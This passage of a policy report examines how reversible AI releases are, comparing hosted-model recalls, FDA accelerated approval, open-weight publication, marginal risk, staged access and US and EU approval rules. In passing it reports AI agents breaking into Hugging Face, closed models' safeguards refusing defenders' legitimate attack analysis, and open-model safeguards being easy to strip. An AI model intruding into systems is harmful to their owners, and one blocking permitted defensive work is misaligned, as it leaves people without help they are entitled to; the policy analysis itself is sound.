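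The episode offers reassurance that a hosted model can be stopped, which is one condition for correcting harm later. It provides little evidence about the other conditions, because nobody publicly identified a victim whose injury had to be traced or compensated. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, an attacker would have had up to three days to save working code, which would have stayed on their computer after the model was turned off on Friday night.

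### Permission that is hard to withdraw

A government can try to avoid such improvised recalls by granting permission with conditions and revoking that permission if a company doesn't meet them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this with medicines since 1992. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign that it probably works, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if they don't.

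In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. An earlier trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks among women who took it, but hadn't established that their babies were healthier. Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women came out in 2019. About 11% of women gave birth before 35 weeks whether they received Makena or a placebo, and the drug didn't reduce serious complications in newborns.

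The FDA's outside advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawing Makena that year. The manufacturer argued that the first trial had included more women at high risk, who might still benefit, and doctors had no other approved drug to offer them. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020. The company used its right to a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and the advisers then voted 14 to 1 against the drug. Makena lost its approval in April 2023, four years after the later trial failed.

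The FDA had a large trial, a known manufacturer and clear legal authority, yet pregnant women kept receiving injections that probably did nothing for them. A hearing protects a company from an arbitrary decision, a protection Anthropic could have used in June 2026, but it also lets the company keep selling its product until the dispute is settled.

Makena was an extreme case of a wider problem that also affected cancer drugs. *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials of accelerated approval cancer drugs* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) identified 18 approved uses whose confirmatory trials had failed. Manufacturers voluntarily withdrew 11 and the FDA revoked one, but six remained on the drugs' official labels. The FDA therefore depended heavily on companies agreeing to withdraw those uses.

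*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 63% had regular approval, 22% had been withdrawn and 15% were still waiting for a decision. Only 43% had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or better. The others may still have helped patients, since a trial can miss a real benefit. Someone with a fatal cancer may also reasonably accept a drug that only might help. But early approvals often stayed in force for years without the evidence that was supposed to justify them.

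Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, and companies must report progress about every six months. A quicker procedure replaces the old hearing, although companies can still meet a senior official and appeal in writing. These changes should shorten the wait for evidence and the argument afterwards, but they can't clarify an ambiguous trial or persuade patients to give up a drug they believe in.

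For AI, a permission with an expiry date might work better than one that the regulator has to revoke. Makena stayed on sale while the FDA made its case, whereas Doctronic's exemption in Utah lapses unless officials extend it. A company that could lose its permission through delay has a reason to produce evidence quickly. But expiry would also cut off patients who rely on a useful service if officials were slow to process an extension, so a regulator would need a way to grant short ones.

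## Releasing model weights

Doctronic's exemption from Utah expires unless the state acts. A government could put a similar expiry date on permission to publish a model's weights, but copies already downloaded would still run after that date.

### What anyone can do after publication

A developer can't recall or update downloaded copies of a model's weights, because they work without contacting its servers. A phone gets security updates because it regularly checks for them and its owner usually wants them. A repaired model is a separate download, and anyone misusing the old version has good reason to ignore it.

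People also modify the copies and share the new versions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba found a serious fault in a Qwen model, the owner of each model derived from it would have to fix their own version.

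The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards built into open models have often been easy to remove.

A few measures are still available after publication. Hugging Face could take the files down, which would stop casual users from finding them, but people who already had a copy would keep it and could upload it elsewhere.

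Pressure on cloud providers is more promising, at least for very large models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has about 744 billion parameters, and IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* notes that even its compressed versions need substantial hardware. Most people who want to use such a model will rent access from a hosting company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. But a well-funded attacker can buy the hardware or find a less careful host abroad. Models small enough for consumer hardware also match the frontier within a year or less, according to an August 2025 estimate in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

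Licence terms work best on companies that are easy to find and have something to lose. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 sensibly requires a safety review of some hosting companies above a revenue threshold, but this requirement does nothing about a criminal who runs the model privately.

Governments can also use trade law. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that US officials have considered restricting American companies' access to Chinese models and have raised the possibility of sanctions against the developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects that stopping American businesses from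 using open models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

The release of a model's weights is permanent, but better defences reduce the harm it can do without anyone having to find the copies. If a hospital repairs a flaw in its network, no copy of any model can exploit that flaw, including copies nobody knows about.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk already posed by existing tools. To estimate it, someone has to pick a type of attacker and a task, then compare how well the attacker would do with and without the new model.

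Suppose a gang breaks into 40 companies a year using hacking software, search engines and older AI models. With a newly published model, it would break into 50. The gang may use the model in all 50 break-ins, but the model's marginal effect is 10 additional break-ins. If companies prevent 15 break-ins by using the same model to find and fix weaknesses, the release leads to five fewer break-ins overall.

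How much a model helps an attacker depends a lot on who the attacker is. A model that turns a novice into a competent hacker might not help a government's hackers at all, so an average over all users could hide the effect on the one group that matters.

Releasing a dangerous model's weights is irreversible, but it may add little irreversible harm. The risk a release adds, called its marginal risk, depends on what attackers can already get. If ten equally capable models are already public, publishing an eleventh is as permanent as publishing the first was, but attackers gain very little from it. A rule based only on whether the developer can undo a release would treat the first and eleventh alike.

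The comparison can also mislead regulators. Suppose each year's best open model lets the gang break into 10 more companies a year than the last. A regulator who compares each release with its predecessor sees a small increase and approves it. After five releases, the gang is breaking into 90 companies a year instead of 40. A regulator who compared every release with the tools available before the first one would see the total increase, but would blame the fifth developer for the effects of the other four releases, which refusing the fifth wouldn't undo. It probably makes more sense to be strictest with whoever is about to publish a dangerous ability for the first time, because refusal can still keep that ability from the public.

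Judging whether two models are similar is also difficult. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model as a possible aid to making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek freely published R1, which outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. Epoch AI's index of overall ability puts the two about level, with 143 for Opus 4 and 142 for R1. But models with similar overall scores may differ widely in how much they can help someone make a weapon. A regulator should therefore test both models on the dangerous task itself before accepting that a release adds no risk.

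Now suppose no similar model is public yet, but a rival will publish one in four months. If a model that helps with virus attacks adds £100 million a year to expected damage, publishing it now adds only about £33 million in total, because the rival's model would add the same damage from then on. The benefits of publishing now shrink in the same way. A developer who argues that someone else will publish soon is therefore also conceding that the public would lose little by waiting.

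The rival's release is only predicted, and it may depend on what other developers do. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, together they can cause a release that none would have made alone. A release in one country reaches all the others, so many people assume that Chinese developers will make restraint elsewhere pointless.

That assumption now looks weaker. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs. China's commerce ministry has also drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop open releases if it wanted to, but has not yet decided how to balance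 openness against control.

### What a few months are worth

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. When they required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. They think the four-month estimate may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests and partly because closed labs don't always release their best models.

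AISI published its comparison of cyber abilities in July. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI doesn't claim to know whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

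Other estimates are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap looks smaller on one benchmark in Anthropic's tests, where models try to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

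One can take these figures to mean that requiring permission to publish model weights achieves little. If a regulator refuses a leading developer a permit and a foreign company publishes an equally capable model four months later, attackers have only a short wait, and researchers lose four months of useful work.

The case for refusal may be even weaker when the applicant isn't at the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February. Epoch AI scores them at 148 and 147, a difference well within the margin of error. If a regulator had stopped only Kimi K2.5, the public would have had a similar model 15 days later. The lag between open and closed models measures how long a leading developer can keep an ability off the public market by withholding its weights. For other applicants, regulators need to know how soon a developer outside their control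 will release a similar open model.

AISI sees the lag more hopefully, as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose a leading hosted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and engineers can repair 150 a month. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, 400 flaws remain for attackers to use. If it appears after seven months, engineers will have repaired them all. If the developer had published the hosted model's weights on the first day, attackers could have started with all 1,000.

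This works only if defenders can use the hosted model. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own servers, as the Manhattan Institute recounts. The months in which only closed models had the best abilities were therefore of little use to them.

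Repairs also have to reach people's computers. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. The four months should therefore run until the hospital installs the update, not until an engineer writes it.

Z.ai tried to use a delay in this way. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, held back the weights for about two weeks of safety work, and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says that as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai says the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Two weeks is not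 long to repair that many, but warning the owners first is clearly better than leaving them to discover the flaws when they are attacked.

A four-month delay would help much less against a new virus, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer. It would still shorten the period in which people are exposed, but they would be almost as vulnerable when the delay ended. A permit requirement for weights therefore helps most where defenders can work quickly and someone has given them the means to do so.

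### The dispute over openness

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of leading American models, and many companies feared that Washington would respond by restricting open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the industry campaign that followed. The campaign's main document was Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

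The signatories argue that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying the highest prices. Customers can keep their data in-house and aren't tied to one supplier, and competition lowers prices. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure.

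The recall of Fable 5 supports the last point. Anthropic's customers lost access to the model in one evening, which couldn't have happened to a company running its own downloaded copy.

The signatories are less convincing when they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A regulator can wait for a hosted model to cause harm and then order a correction, but once a model's weights are published, the evidence would come too late for that model and could help only with the next one. That may be good enough if harms grow gradually from one model to the next, so that a few small frauds give warning of larger ones, but not if the first serious harm is an epidemic.

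Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems aren't inherently less secure than closed ones. US government tests cited by the Manhattan Institute give this some support, since OpenAI's open gpt-oss model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A shop worried that an outsider might take over its AI assistant could be quite safe with a well-made open model. But the hijacking tests don't cover someone who downloads the same model to commit a crime and, unlike the shop, wants to remove its safeguards.

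Amodei replied to the letter three days after its publication. He agrees with much of it and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposes a blanket ban but wants mandatory safety testing before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He would rather settle such questions by testing than assume the answer, and he accepts that testing would have to be global and include China.

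Amodei doesn't say what test result should stop a release. The same result could reasonably block an open model but not a closed one, because a provider can add filters to a hosted model and withdraw it if they fail. Testing both kinds equally would then block a larger share of open models. That follows from sorting by reversibility, but it would also benefit companies that sell closed models, including Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks see a risk of regulatory capture.

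Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, which create demand for its chips beyond a handful of large AI companies, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains. The Trump administration, which favours open weights, has told developers that it won't put open models through its voluntary safety tests.

Leading American labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes granting it on the condition that the labs release capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations. The Institute hopes this would give developers an alternative to Chinese models, which it thinks carry security risks. It admits that only a narrow range of models would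 be good enough to compete, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property.

This proposal fits the idea of marginal risk fairly well. A lab could wait until defenders had used its hosted model for some months, then publish a version no more dangerous than the Chinese models already available. The schedule is worrying, because if thousands of companies expect a new model in March, evaluators will be under pressure to pass it in February, and the release can't be undone if they pass it by mistake. The proposal would be safer if the exemption still applied when no model passed and none was released.

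### Releasing in stages

Özcan and colleagues want developers to match a model's openness to the evidence that it is safe. Their approach, put together from recommendations to several groups, would work roughly as follows:

1. Government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology agree on specific threats, tests for them, and thresholds of acceptable risk.
2. The developer tests the model before release and sets out the evidence that it is safe enough.
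3. If the model stays below the thresholds, the developer can publish its weights. They expect most models to qualify.
4. If the model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer lets only vetted researchers download it, much as some medical databases give access only to approved users.
5. Other researchers can use the model in an isolated environment without getting the weights.

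Some future models might be too dangerous for any kind of open release. Better ways of tracing copies might eventually allow wider access to other models. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that vetting people and running isolated environments costs money, but think developers committed to openness should be prepared to spend it.

A developer that gives researchers access to a model without releasing its weights can still correct the model, end a researcher's access, or publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. It can always expand access, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, but it can't reliably withdraw weights it has published. But some research, including some safety research, needs the weights themselves.

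Letting vetted researchers download the weights is less reversible than it appears, because each recipient gets a complete copy. If each recipient has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, 20 recipients have about an 18% chance of at least one leak within a year. With 500 recipients, the chance is over 99%. Even if each recipient's risk is only 0.1% a year, the chance with 500 is 39%. A programme for 20 laboratories may be a sensible compromise, but one for 500 is close to a slow public release.

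A leak or theft of model weights is as irreversible as publication, and no rule about releases can prevent it. The signatories of the July letter are right that attackers can breach closed models too. Theft could be worse than publication in one respect. When a developer publishes a model, defenders know that attackers may have it and can start preparing. A government that stole the weights would probably keep quiet, so defenders might believe they still had months to prepare. A policy that relies on closed weights therefore also needs security rules for the servers that hold them and a duty to report thefts quickly.

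## How prior approval works

The United States requires companies to get permission before they sell a new drug, and a government could likewise require developers to get permission before they publish a model's weights. Prior approval rules work very differently from one another, and changing one part of a rule can determine whether a dangerous model is released.

### The parts of an approval rule

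In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as requiring both some minimum of experiments on a product and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Officials can't act on test results if a developer may publish its model whatever the tests find, and they may well refuse the wrong models if they can decide without any tests.

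Someone drafting such a rule for model weights would have to settle seven things:

- **Trigger:** which releases need approval, for example those of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- **Evidence:** what the developer must provide, such as tests of whether the model gives competent help with making a virus.
- **Burden of proof:** who loses if the evidence is unclear.
- **Time limit:** how long the agency has to decide.
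- **Silence:** what happens if the agency misses the deadline.
- **Conditions:** what the agency can demand in return for a yes, such as a month's warning to hospitals whose software the model can break into.
- **Appeal:** who can overturn the decision, and whether the developer may publish in the meantime.

With the same staff and tests, prior approval can have different results depending on whether the agency's silence counts as approval or refusal. Suppose 30 developers apply in a year to an agency with two teams, each of which needs 45 days to test a model. Together the teams can test about 16 models a year. If silence for 30 days counts as approval, every developer can publish before the tests on its model are finished, unless the agency refuses on incomplete evidence. If silence counts as refusal, 14 developers are still waiting at the end of the year, perhaps including some whose models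 pose little risk.

American drug law has treated a regulator's silence both as permission and as refusal. Under a 1938 law, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug was still not on sale when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold. Trials of experimental drugs still follow the older approach, and a company can generally start one 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects.

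This division roughly follows reversibility. Doctors can stop a trial with 40 volunteers, although they may not be able to undo harm to an individual volunteer. The case for treating silence as refusal is therefore much stronger for published weights than for a small trial of a hosted model.

The burden of proof can matter just as much. Suppose the tests leave a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The agency refuses approval if the developer has to show that the chance is below 5%, but the developer can publish if the agency has to show that the model is more likely dangerous than not. In the earlier example, waiting was better when the chance was above about 14%, so the second rule would allow a release that ought to wait.

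Appeals also work differently for weights. Makena stayed on sale while its manufacturer argued with the FDA, but if a developer could publish weights while its appeal was pending, the government would gain nothing by winning. The weights have to stay private until the appeal is over, so a slow court can delay publication for a long time even when the refusal was doubtful.

Carpenter and Ezell don't think drug approval would transfer easily to AI. They say that the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks spread from one person to another, and many actors are involved in making and using a model. Published weights are easier to define than a hosted model in one respect, because they are a fixed file and a hosted model may change every few weeks. But other people then fine-tune the file, so an agency would need to test copies deliberately made more dangerous, and it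 still couldn't test every version that people might make later. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable.

### What the United States did in 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a government review of AI models but gave officials no power to refuse approval. It applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies by comparing their cyber abilities with a classified threshold. Developers may voluntarily ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting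 requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing AI models.

The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The cut from 90 days to 30 probably matters less than it would under a permit system, because the developer can go ahead after 30 days even if the government hasn't responded or has found problems.

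The trigger has a large gap because it covers only cyber abilities. A model that couldn't break into a computer but could competently help someone make a biological virus would fall outside it. The government can still examine biological risks through separate agreements, which are also voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May, five leading developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models, and that the centre's evaluations also cover biological and chemical weapons.

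Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini note that the order gives officials no deadline for responding and leaves developers little scope to challenge a designation. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. These omissions matter because the government has done more than give advice. When OpenAI later previewed GPT-5.6, the government approved access customer by customer.

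That is much closer to prior approval. One advantage is that a small group of known customers is the kind of limited trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, and OpenAI could cut off any of them. But the June order doesn't specify what evidence would reverse a rejection, how long a decision should take or where a customer could appeal.

On 4 August, officials met AI companies at the White House to explain the finished framework. The officials told the companies that open-weight models from Chinese developers would not face the tests, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). The exemption reportedly covers American open-weight models too (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

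The government reviews hosted models, which their providers can withdraw, but exempts published weights, which nobody can withdraw. A rule based on reversibility would require review of published weights, whether or not it also covered hosted models.

Officials haven't publicly given a reason for the exemption. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest when he told a security conference that the administration wants to support American open-source AI, which he said has a "tremendous role". He also said a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. The second remark is an objection to mandatory rules in general, so it doesn't explain why a voluntary review should leave out open models.

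There is a better case for the exemption. A Chinese developer probably wouldn't give American intelligence officials an unreleased model, and exempting only Chinese models would put American open developers at a disadvantage. The government can also download an open model and test it like anyone else. And if hosted models usually develop dangerous abilities some months before open ones, defenders can learn from reviews of hosted models what open ones will soon be able to do.

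The last point is the strongest, but it depends on open models lagging behind closed ones. If an open model gets a dangerous ability first, the review will give no warning. Testing a model after publication still helps with defence, but it is too late to prevent the release.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the framework's details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. The White House then turned to a voluntary accord with six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they met on 3 December and set dates for hiring outside auditors, forming board committees and adopting internal controls. None of these steps concerns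 publishing weights, and the government had not announced a reversal of the August exemption.

### Bills in Congress and the European Union's powers

Licensing used to have more support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, before political opinion in Washington turned against regulation.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is the bill that comes closest to a permit for releasing model weights. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. They could not deploy a system until they had done so, and the bill counts open-source release as deployment. Violations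 would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but a developer that had cooperated fully could publish the weights immediately, even if those risks were serious. The bill requires the experiments in Carpenter and Ezell's definition but not a licence that depends on them. It does require the department to recommend licensing requirements to Congress within 360 days, so its sponsors may see it as a first step towards licensing.

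The bill also doesn't specify a time limit. If "participate in the program" means only signing up and answering requests, a developer could publish quickly. If the department decides it means finishing the tests, a shortage of testers could block a release indefinitely without anyone refusing it.

A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. A broader draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn reuses the bill's section headings. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so a new version is possible.

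Recent proposals would mostly let officials stop a model in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte. That month three other members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, but they had not yet published the bill's text. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs,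 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill's "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models.

An emergency power can protect the public from published model weights only if officials use it before publication, so they need advance notice of a release and time to examine the model. Without notice, they might first hear of a model after thousands of people had downloaded it. A law that combined advance notice with a power to object would be an approval rule under which a release counts as approved unless officials object.

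A proposal from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, would require true prior approval. High-risk systems would need federal permission before release, and companies would have to show in isolated government facilities that the systems are safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She hasn't yet introduced the framework as a bill, and it includes many other measures, such as union seats on company boards and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Someone who wanted permits only for dangerous weights would have to separate them from the rest of the proposal.

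The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 training operations, a level at which the law presumes "systemic risk". Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

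Neither the Hawley-Blumenthal bill nor the AI Act requires a developer to get approval before publishing weights. The EU's rules cover the open models that the American review leaves out, and the threat of a large fine may make a developer more careful before release. But the Commission's strongest remedy is a recall, which does little once the weights are public.

### Delay and capture

Delay is the most obvious drawback of any approval rule. If an agency holds up 100 models for a month each to find two dangerous ones, people lose 100 months of use in total. A trigger that exempted the 90 weakest models would reduce this to 10 months, and would still cover both dangerous models if neither was among the 90.

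Cairncross's worry about obsolete rules applies to some extent to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. If developers found ways to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. A law can avoid this problem by setting the procedure, deadlines and right of appeal itself, and letting the agency update its tests and thresholds.

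An agency also needs enough people to meet its deadlines. The American testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Giving it the power to block releases now would probably lead to either long queues or approvals that meant little.

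Critics fear that this reporting line will lead officials to soften findings to please the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a new regulator, modelled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. Companies know their own models well, so their involvement could improve the tests. It could also let the largest companies set requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

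Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding which companies got a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders won't know the criteria, the companies covered or the reasoning behind any result.

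Some secrecy is reasonable. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train their models to pass, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. The government could still publish who must apply, what kinds of ability it tests, how long reviews take and how often it objects, just as driving examiners publish the rules of the test but not each candidate's route.

### Informal pressure

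The June order shows that a government can say it is not licensing AI models and still have considerable control over their release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to suspend Anthropic's newest models. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers think a model designated under the order would also be a strong candidate for export controls. A developer may therefore submit to a "voluntary" review, or drop a customer whom officials dislike, because it fears the consequences of refusing.

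Informal arrangements can be reasonable in an emergency because they are faster and more flexible. Officials can approve 20 hospitals today and leave the harder cases for next week, whereas a formal rule might make everyone wait. As a permanent arrangement, informal approval gives a company less protection than a licensing law would, because officials have no deadline and issue no written refusal that the company could appeal.

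Some newer bills try to prevent this kind of pressure. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bill would go further. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits after what happened in June, but they would also protect its competitors, including developers of open models who have no lobbyists in Washington.

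### Free speech

In the United States, requiring a permit to publish weights also raises a constitutional problem. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which block speech before it is published. Defenders of open models can argue that weights convey information to the researchers who study them, and that American courts have treated some computer code as speech in disputes over encryption. Supporters of permits can answer that the government wants to control what the weights do when run, not any idea they express. It isn't settled which argument would win.

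An October 2026 proposal would build First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, so that the rule might survive even if courts decided that weights are speech. The Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is a good guide to what those protections might need to include. Maryland required cinemas to get a licence before showing a film. The Court struck the system down and held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed period. To ban a film, the censor itself must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly.

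Applying those requirements to weights would put the burden of proof on the government and make its silence count as approval. Sorting by reversibility implies nearly the opposite, because a mistaken approval, unlike most mistaken refusals, is permanent. A rule could reduce this conflict by delaying the release of the weights for, say, 30 days, and for a few weeks longer if the agency asks a judge to block it. The developer would know the longest possible wait, and the government would have time to test the model before anyone could download it.

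The agency would lose by default if it missed the deadline, so it would need enough staff to test every covered model in time. That favours requiring approval for fewer models. The agency would also have to persuade a judge, which is hard with a secret threshold. A judge can read classified test results in private, but a developer that can't see them will struggle to challenge them.

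## How acts could be sorted

An agency that loses by default whenever it misses a deadline has no time to spend on harmless releases, so it needs a way to pick out the acts that deserve review. European and American law already contain tests of reversibility, and two 2026 proposals apply the idea to AI in more detail.

### Reversibility in EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, many of which it lists in an annex. The European Commission can add a use to that list if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there. Article 7(2), in the 2024 text from the Council of the European Union, gives eleven criteria for this judgement. One is whether the system's outcomes are "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting them.

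The rest of the sentence leaves the criterion with little effect. It says that outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". The Commission can only add uses that threaten one of those three things, so nearly every candidate will count as hard to reverse. A hiring tool that rejects women for their sex infringes a fundamental right, so the law treats the result as hard to reverse even if the employer corrects it the next morning.

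Without such a clause, a company could argue that its hiring tool is low-risk because rejected applicants can complain. Under another criterion, the Commission must disregard claims for damages when it considers what redress people have, so a company can't make its product look safer by pointing out that victims could sue. But a criterion with this clause gives the same answer for almost every candidate, so it does little to sort them.

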